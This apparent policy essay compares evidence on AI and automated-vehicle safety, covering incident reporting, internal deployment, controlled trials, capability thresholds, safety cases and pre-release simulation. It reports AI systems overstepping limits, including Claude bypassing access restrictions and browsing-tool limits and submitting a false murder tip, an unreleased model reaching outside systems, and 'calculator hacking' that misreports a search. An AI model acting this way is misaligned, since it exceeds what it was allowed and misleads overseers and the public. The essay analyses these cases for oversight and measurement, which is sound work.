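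For ordinary use, it reported a 65% fall in the rate of answers that didn't fully meet its standards, but not the rate itself. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad answer each week, a 65% fall would leave 42,000 still getting one. If it had been 1%, the same fall would leave 4,200.

"Bad" here means an answer that is undesired under OpenAI's guidelines. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often disagree about whether the model failed. OpenAI could get closer to a human baseline by asking friends, teachers and helpline volunteers to answer the same messages, and having clinicians rate the replies without knowing who wrote them. That would compare the answers, but it wouldn't show what happened to the people who received them.

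Judging whether an AI model caused an outcome requires a comparison group. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3%, or about 30 people, credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. These reports shouldn't be dismissed, but suicidal thoughts often pass. The survey had no similar group of students without Replika, so there is no way to tell from it how many would have recovered anyway.

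A developer could create such a group by giving a new safety feature to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Suppose that 1% of people who show signs of suicidal planning attempt suicide within the following three months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction, a study would need roughly 160,000 of these people in each half. Few hospitals could recruit that many, but several times as many may use ChatGPT in a single week. Finding out what happened to them without violating their privacy would be difficult, and so would justifying the delay for the other half. Because the study would compare two versions of ChatGPT, it wouldn't show whether people are better off with ChatGPT than without it.

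Still, the October update is decent evidence that developers learn from real use, which is one premise of iterative deployment. In a separate test of difficult mental-health conversations, including signs of psychosis and mania, the previous GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 27% of the time, and the update raised this to 92%. OpenAI also announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases, though hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT by then.

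### What the public records contain

Outside the companies, most records of AI harm come from the news. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, collects reports of harms and near misses involving AI of every kind, including cars and faked videos. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled over about the same period, from 100 million to 300 million, so incidents per user may well have fallen. The rise may also simply reflect journalists' growing interest in AI. A count of news stories isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the database is useful for learning what kinds of failure to look for.

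Two laws now require developers to report some incidents themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. It also covers a loss of control or a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls. It excludes most harms that a chatbot might do to one person at a time.

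The European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. These incidents can include a single death, even if the AI contributed to it only indirectly, as well as serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

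| Record | What it counts | Does it give exposure? | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles | Crashes with the automation on, or on shortly before, whatever the cause | No, but Waymo publishes its miles | Everyone, except for parts that companies black out |
| Developers' usage studies | Users, messages and topics | Yes | Everyone, in the form the developer chooses |
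| AI Incident Database | Harms and near misses in published reports | No | Everyone |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | No | State officials, with anonymised public summaries from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | No | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

The US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the company's mileage. To be as open as Waymo, a chatbot developer would have to publish how much its chatbot is used for each task, along with the failures in each.

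The car order also requires companies to report a crash whether or not the automation caused it. Companies therefore report some trivial crashes, but people outside the companies decide which ones matter. Under the AI laws, a developer has to report a harm only after learning of it and deciding that its model contributed. If someone hurts themselves after following a chatbot's advice, the developer may never find out. If it does, it has an obvious interest in doubting that the chatbot contributed.

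### A false tip that took 81 days to reach the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described actions Claude took on real websites during testing and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or fee, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less serious than the four cybersecurity incidents.

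On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model filled in the form as if it were a possible witness who had seen someone matching the description nearby. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

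Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, after another nine days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them where to look.

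A stricter reporting deadline would have changed little. Anthropic knew about the tip for only nine of the 81 days, fewer than the 15 SB 53 allows, and SB 53 wouldn't have applied to such a minor incident. Most of the delay happened because nobody knew about the incident. When a robotaxi hits a car, the other driver knows at once, but the police had no reason to suspect that an AI had written to them.

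It is also hard to say exactly what went wrong. ABC News quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. One could blame the model for inventing a witness, the people who wrote the instructions, or the lack of a check before the form was submitted. Anthropic acted on several of these possible causes. It shut down the automated test, added a validation step for future tests, and is changing Claude's training. It also cut off live internet access for all internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

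The Straits Times mistakenly listed the White House among the organisations affected, whereas Anthropic wrote only that it had briefed the White House. An incident database that relies on news stories can easily pick up small errors like this.

One of the four cybersecurity incidents in Anthropic's internal tests happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, even though it had the transcripts and could read them. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Harm should be easier to find in internal tests than after release, because a developer has less freedom to read its customers' conversations and can't see at all what people do with open weights on their own computers.

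The wider search of 481 million transcripts is more reassuring, but not conclusive. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, if each were an independent test. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like, so they were probably easier to find than a new kind of incident.

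Other developers have had similar problems. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. Comparing six reports from one company with four categories from another does not show which has the safer models, because outsiders do not know how much each company tested or how hard it looked. A longer list is not necessarily a worse record, since a company that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to disclose. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these cases.

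### Use before release

The false tip came from a test inside Anthropic. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" to mean that a developer makes a system available only within its own organisation. They expect developers to deploy their most advanced systems this way first, partly because they gain so much from using AI to speed up their own AI research. Developers may never release some systems, either to keep that advantage to themselves or to prevent competitors from copying them.

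Exposure therefore starts before a model's public release. A count that began at release would leave out the January 2026 cybersecurity incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The models in those four incidents also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models, as is normal for such tests. Internal use may therefore be riskier than the same amount of public use, and the public can't see how much internal use there is or most of the incidents that result.

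Before automated cars carry passengers, companies do some of their testing on public streets, where other people can watch. For years California required companies with testing permits to report how far their automated vehicles had driven and how often the automation had to hand over control. Stix and colleagues found little public information about how AI companies use their own systems. They recommend that developers test models for scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend, before using them internally. They also recommend rules about who may use the most capable systems, and sharing information about those systems with selected outsiders, including government agencies.

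Outsiders get a little information about incidents and internal use. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to examine the cybersecurity incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. SB 53 also requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But METR's agreement came after the incidents, and the California summaries describe how a company sees its risks without reporting how much it uses its models internally. The law could cover more without much new language, because Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed laws in the US and EU and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them.

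If a developer postpones releasing a model but its staff keep using it, the public loses the benefits while some of the risks continue, perhaps with weaker safeguards. A delay reduces those risks only if the developer also limits internal use, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused access to a model inside the company.

### Benefits are missing from the records too

People who favour early release can reply that nobody counts the benefits either. Incident databases have no entry for the patient who went to hospital because a chatbot recognised a symptom. A family that blames ChatGPT for a teenager's death can go to court, as one has, but someone who decides to stay alive after talking to ChatGPT usually has no reason to tell anyone. Delaying a chatbot might therefore lead to deaths that nobody records, like those in the invisible graveyard that Frazier and Thierer describe for cars.

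If talking to ChatGPT prevented or caused one death for every 10,000 people who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, it would save or kill about 120 people a week, or over 6,000 a year. Nobody has shown that it does either, so people who want to delay release can't treat the missing data as evidence of harm. Delaying release wouldn't necessarily supply the data, because many of these effects appear only when people use the system.

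That reply works best for harms that are about as large and as reversible as the benefits. It is weaker for rare disasters, because they might be permanent and a good record in everyday use does little to rule them out.

Developers are still responsible for collecting usage and incident data. A regulator could allow a limited release on condition that the developer publishes how much people use the model for each kind of task, how often it fails, and what an outside team finds when it follows up with a sample of consenting users. The learning by use in Gans's model depends on someone finding out what happened to the users.

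## Controlled trials of single uses of AI

Controlled trials supply the comparison group that usage records lack. They work best for defined tasks that people already do and somebody can score. Such tasks are also the uses of general-purpose AI most like driving, so the net-benefit argument extends to them most easily.

### Tutors that raise scores and tutors that lower them

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google and its partner Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. The trial covered 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random within each school and grade, used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The feature mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. Teachers planned and led the lessons, students worked in pairs, and an outside company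 set the tests.

The classrooms with Gemini did better by 0.26 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students in comparable countries typically gain only 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year, which is why a gain made in eight weeks can equal more than a year of progress.

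Stronger students benefited more. Google estimated that a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. It randomly assigned some grades to use the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other maths software. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the gains were small for almost everyone.

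Khan Academy without the AI tutor seems to produce similar gains, though this comparison relies on estimates from other research because no group in the trial used the website alone. Student activity records also suggest that the tutor added little. The typical student sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

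The University of Maryland built an AI assistant for its 40,000 students, and its provost asked for a trial before the launch, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). In autumn 2025, 15 instructors, chosen at random from 30, added the assistant to their courses. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course, which would be enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the estimated fall was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support.

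Students with the tutor also took part much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. If some of this work counted towards the final grade, part of the fall in grades may reflect work they didn't do more than material they didn't learn. Even so, the university had good reason to be glad it waited, because the trial exposed only the students of 15 instructors to a tool that probably harmed them, and everyone else lost at most a semester's use of it.

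A larger trial soon found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, such as exam-practice tutors and simulated business clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, with the later classes as the comparison group. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations.

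| Place | How students used the AI | Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons a teacher led | Independent maths test | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | When they chose to ask it for help, in remedial sessions | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| University of Maryland | When they chose to, alongside the course | Final grade | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | In activities their instructor designed | Exam without AI | +0.32 |

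Li and colleagues think their result differs from Maryland's because instructors designed the tools themselves. That may be right, but the Maryland instructors also chose the tutor's course materials and whether it would explain things directly or coach. The instructors in the larger trial had volunteered and received regular training, and the two trials measured learning differently, so neither trial can isolate the feature that caused the difference in results.

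Whether the effect is positive or negative therefore depends on the setting, and nobody can yet predict it reliably. Few good studies exist. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 20 of more than 800 papers on AI in schools. AI usually helped students while they had access to it, but the results were mixed once they had to work without it.

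Most of these trials compared an AI tutor with ordinary lessons, whereas the debate over cars compares automated vehicles with human drivers. *StudentBench* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It randomly assigned students an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor for questions like those on the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, and reports equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring. "Equivalent" allows for a difference of up to a quarter of a standard deviation in learning gains, so one kind of tutor could still be noticeably better.

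An AI tutor could be worse than a human one and still be worth having, because most students who use an AI tutor would otherwise have had no tutor. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring at about 0.3 standard deviations, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student each year, compared with about $15 for the Tennessee programme.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

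Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training. A tool called AI Consult checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a red warning if it finds a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge the warning but makes the final decision.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers who did or did not have an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits where officers had the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

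Fewer documented errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without AI said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A newer trial measured patients' health directly. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the difference because the groups had different mixes of clinics, with one clinic supplying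 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% in the other.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. Reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans that officers recorded with AI. The trial could have missed a real benefit because treatment rarely fails. If AI cut treatment failures by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors in the earlier study, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group, rather than the roughly 4,700 in this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

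The trial also shows how much the result depends on the officer using the tool, who can catch bad advice but also ignore good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 4% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the experts thought that most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

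AI Consult is therefore more like Autopilot than a robotaxi. The evidence may justify using it as a second opinion, especially at four cents per patient, but doesn't show that GPT-4o could safely treat patients alone.

### Letting the AI decide

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

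This is the closest counterpart in AI to California's staged permits, which let robotaxi companies test with a safety driver before they test without one. The short list limits what one mistake can do, as mapped streets do for robotaxis. Doctors' reviews also provide a rough baseline by showing how often a doctor would have chosen differently.

The two thresholds are too low to reveal rare errors. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. Such rates are probably acceptable for skin creams but would be far too high for drugs that can kill. Because the pilot has no comparison group, it also can't show whether patients' skin clears up sooner than it would have with a doctor.

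AI hurricane forecasts can be checked against a baseline without a trial, because the US National Hurricane Center publishes an official forecast for every storm and the storm's actual path is known within days. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September, by as much as 30% five days ahead. Its predictions of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones.

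The centre has used AI models since June 2025, so its official forecast isn't a purely human baseline. The model's lead is more impressive if forecasters could already take its predictions into account. They still issue the warnings themselves, so they can reject a prediction that looks wrong.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Trials can also measure harm. Many people fear that AI will help someone with little training make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of the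 time, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, participants with AI had lost some confidence in it, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

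But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This result is so uncertain that it offers only weak reassurance. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

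The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models would not turn typical novices into competent virologists within two months. It didn't test trained biologists, teams or later models, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The average novice may also be the wrong person to study. Suppose that AI gives decisive help to one novice in a thousand, perhaps someone unusually patient and good at questioning it. The chance that the AI group of 77 included such a person is about 7%, and that person would have added only one success, which nobody could have distinguished from luck. But a group of a thousand would-be attackers would include one such person on average, and one might be enough for an attack to succeed.

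### What a model adds to existing tools

Both groups in the biology trial could search the internet, so the trial measured only what AI added to it. This is called marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which concerns models with open weights. An assessor has to:

1. identify the threat, including who would attack and how
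2. estimate the risk that exists without the model
3. describe the existing defences
4. look for evidence that the model adds to the risk
5. ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk
6. state the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

If a model explains how to write a phishing email, for example, the assessor asks how many more people would lose money than if the criminals had used a search engine and a template. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier research on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was mostly too incomplete to show how much open models added to the risk. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It advised the government to monitor the models but not yet restrict them, because the evidence of added risk was insufficient.

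The comparison is sensible for the same reason that *h* belongs in the argument for cars. Harm that would have happened anyway should not count against a model. The same applies to benefits. If Khan Academy already produces most of the gain in Tennessee, that part of the gain is not a benefit of the AI tutor. A developer that subtracts what people can already do from the harms but not from the benefits makes its model look better than it is.

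The choice of baseline matters a great deal when new models are released often. If each of ten releases makes an attacker 7% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release looks important, but together they almost double the attacker's chances. The biology trial avoided this problem by blocking AI for the comparison group, but a study that compared each new model only with the last would miss the combined increase.

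One developer's release can also raise the baseline risk against which other releases are compared. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Without conditions like these, every developer could cite another's release and claim that its own adds no risk.

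### From single uses to the whole model

The tool that reduced recorded errors in Nairobi ran on GPT-4o, as did the tutor that lowered grades in Maryland. In OpenAI's comparison, clinicians found more undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from GPT-4o than from the updated GPT-5. Even if all of these results are correct, they don't show whether releasing GPT-4o did more good than harm.

In principle, one could add up *m* × (*h* − *s*) for every use of a model. But researchers have measured these quantities for only a few uses, and they tend to pick ones that look promising or alarming. The results also have no common unit, so the total would depend heavily on how one weighed exam scores against missed diagnoses.

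A car company can add uses one at a time, as Waymo did when it moved from city streets to freeways, and a regulator can withdraw one use without withdrawing the others. When a developer releases a general-purpose model, a nurse, a student and a fraudster can all start using it for different purposes on the same day. DeepMind's hurricane model does only one kind of task, so it doesn't have this problem.

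Trials also miss the worst uses of AI because people planning fraud or other serious misuse don't volunteer to be observed. Those who join a study of maths lessons, for example, are there to learn maths. Even if misusers enrolled at their normal rate, trials would rarely include the most dangerous ones. If one user in ten million causes a serious disaster, a trial with 7,200 participants, like the one at 19 universities, would have to run about 1,400 times before researchers could expect to see one such person. Developers therefore look for these dangers separately, with tests and capability thresholds.

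Regulators could approve uses instead of models, as Utah has done. This works well for a product that a company builds around a model, such as AI Consult, because the company decides what the product does and can withdraw it if a trial goes badly. This approach constrains the underlying model much less. For example, someone whom Nolla's AI turns away can still ask a chatbot about stronger drugs, although the chatbot can't issue the prescription.

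Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and doctors may then prescribe it for others. But a doctor still decides whether each patient should get the drug, and a drug, unlike a general-purpose model, can't help anyone write malicious software. The developer of a hosted model can provide some of the doctor's oversight by refusing dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who keep making them. With open weights, anyone who downloads the model can remove the refusals and use it for whatever they like.

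## Tests and safety cases made before release

When Waymo first carried passengers without a driver, it had almost no driverless crash record to justify doing so. A new AI model also has no record of public use when it is released. In both fields, developers have to use evidence gathered while few people are exposed to a system to predict how it will behave. Car companies can gather some of this evidence on the streets their cars will later use, but AI developers have to anticipate whatever people might ask a model to do, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

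### What a car company can test

In a simulator, engineers can send the software through the same junction thousands of times with small changes, such as a pedestrian who steps out half a second later. This is cheap and hurts nobody, but simulated pedestrians do only what the modellers thought of. A test track lets engineers check real brakes and sensors, though in far fewer situations. On public roads, the car drives in real traffic with a safety driver who takes over when it makes a mistake. Engineers then have to work out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

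Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan want an outside body to test automated vehicles before large-scale deployment, and they say no systematic programme of this kind exists. Their Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam, in which the car faces set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, at several levels of risk. The test includes ordinary driving because, in a study they cite, over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

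The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Crashes are so rare that a plain simulation would need billions of miles, so the simulator makes dangerous moments much more frequent and then corrects for this. Suppose that a dangerous cut-in happens once every 10,000 miles and the car crashes in 1% of them, or once per million miles. A plain simulation of 100,000 miles would most likely contain no crash. If the simulator produces a cut-in every 10 miles instead, the same distance will contain about 100 crashes. Each counts as a thousandth of a crash because cut-ins were a thousand times too common, which gives the correct estimate of one crash per million miles.

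The testers need a realistic model of traffic, but they don't need to know how the car's software works. If the model leaves out a danger, such as a confusing construction zone, the simulator can't make that danger occur more often.

### Careful and competent drivers

A test also needs a pass mark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer than they would be without them. British courts use much the same standard to decide whether a person drove carelessly.

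This is a higher bar than the average driver, so a car that satisfied RAND's most permissive policy could easily fail it.

Waymo's researchers had no crash rates for careful drivers, so they built a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022 they compared this model with Waymo's software in simulations of real fatal crashes. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo ran this comparison on its own product, but other companies and regulators could use the same approach.

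One could set a similar standard for some uses of AI. The tool in Nairobi, for example, could be held to the standard of a careful and competent clinical officer. A general-purpose model would need hundreds of such standards, and for some uses it isn't clear who the careful and competent human would be.

### From test results to a safety case

No test covers everything, so companies combine their evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. Each case covers a system's use in a given context. A company might begin by claiming that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in central Phoenix. It then breaks this claim into smaller ones, such as that the car stops safely when a sensor fails, until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can challenge. UL 4600, a safety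 standard that Koopman helped to write, provides methods for assessing such a case.

Waymo has published criteria for deciding whether a new version of its software is free of "unreasonable risk". Liu and colleagues say the criteria cover hazards from the system's design, the way the car drives, and the running of the service. But they object that car companies reveal few details of their test procedures. Outsiders therefore know what Waymo checks, but not how hard its tests are to pass.

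AI developers have begun to adopt the same practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists protections for each stage of a model's life: sealed test environments during research, behaviour tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and safeguards against misuse and unintended behaviour once the public uses it.

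OpenAI's September guidelines also cover who decides whether a training run goes ahead. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. These rules are sensible, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, too, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. In Britain, by contrast, the government must authorise an automated vehicle.

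The safety cases also differ in the context they have to cover. A robotaxi's safety case covers a set of streets, speeds and weather conditions, while one for a general-purpose model has to cover any situation in which people use it.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) explains why this makes deployment hard to justify. In standard risk management, a developer first describes how people will use and might misuse a system, and decides how much risk is acceptable. The developer then estimates the risk and compares it with that limit. With frontier AI, even the first step is difficult. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. The paper doesn't propose solutions, and it lists deployment decisions among the areas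 with unsolved problems.

### Why AI frameworks use capability thresholds

Any car can kill someone, so regulators ask how often that will happen, while AI safety frameworks mostly focus on whether a model can do something dangerous at all, such as help someone build a biological weapon.

The expected harm from this kind of misuse is roughly

*people who try* × *chance that the model's help makes them succeed* × *damage if they do*

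The expected harm that a model adds through misuse is the product of how many people would try to cause harm with it, how much it would help them, and how much damage would result. Nobody knows how many would try, and the damage could be enormous. But if the model can't help, the product is zero whatever the other two factors are. A developer can also test the model's ability in its own offices without exposing anyone to harm. A capability threshold therefore lets the developer reach a conclusion about safety without estimating the number of attempts or the damage, which it would have to do to show that harm stays below a tolerated rate.

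This approach stops working when a model crosses the threshold, as Astra did for cybersecurity. The developer then has to show that its safeguards will keep the ability away from people who would misuse it, and the unknown number of attackers matters again. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires risk to be sufficiently minimised, but that doesn't settle how much risk may remain.

A threshold also depends on testers finding out everything a model can do. A dangerous model may look safe if they prompt it badly or give it too few tools. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to avoid such underestimates as a common feature of companies' policies. Companies can also change their thresholds. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its rules outdated and was rewriting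 them, after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during a test.

### Thirty million harmless conversations

Some misbehaviour occurs at a measurable rate. For example, a chatbot might falsely tell one user in 5,000 that it has searched the web. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations, a developer needs about 30 million conversations without that harm. These have to come from real use, because 30 million invented exam questions would reveal little about how a model answers someone with chest pain.

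A popular chatbot has enough traffic to establish a limit on how often a harm occurs. If a conversation averages ten messages, ChatGPT's users had 30 million conversations about every three hours in mid-2025. But a new model has no such traffic before its release, and somebody has to recognise the harm when it occurs. If the developer's detector misses half of the cases, establishing the same limit takes 60 million conversations without an alarm instead of 30 million.

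A model that passed this test could still have up to 180 harmful conversations a week on ChatGPT. That rate may be acceptable for rude answers, but not for help with a pathogen. People would have to use a model for about three centuries without a catastrophe to show in this way that it causes one less than once a century.

### Replaying old conversations through a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) offers a partial solution, called Deployment Simulation.

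1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, and removes identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, which removes the old model's reply.
3. The new model writes a reply instead.
4. Another AI model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.
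5. After release, OpenAI measures the same rates in real conversations and compares them with its forecast.

OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Simulating deployment correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. A set of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models, which OpenAI already used in release decisions, was right in only 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every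 rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption is hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

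AI agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send requests to other computers. If an unreleased model did this on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. In the best version, an AI judge choosing between a real session and a simulated one was wrong 49.5% of the time, little better than guessing.

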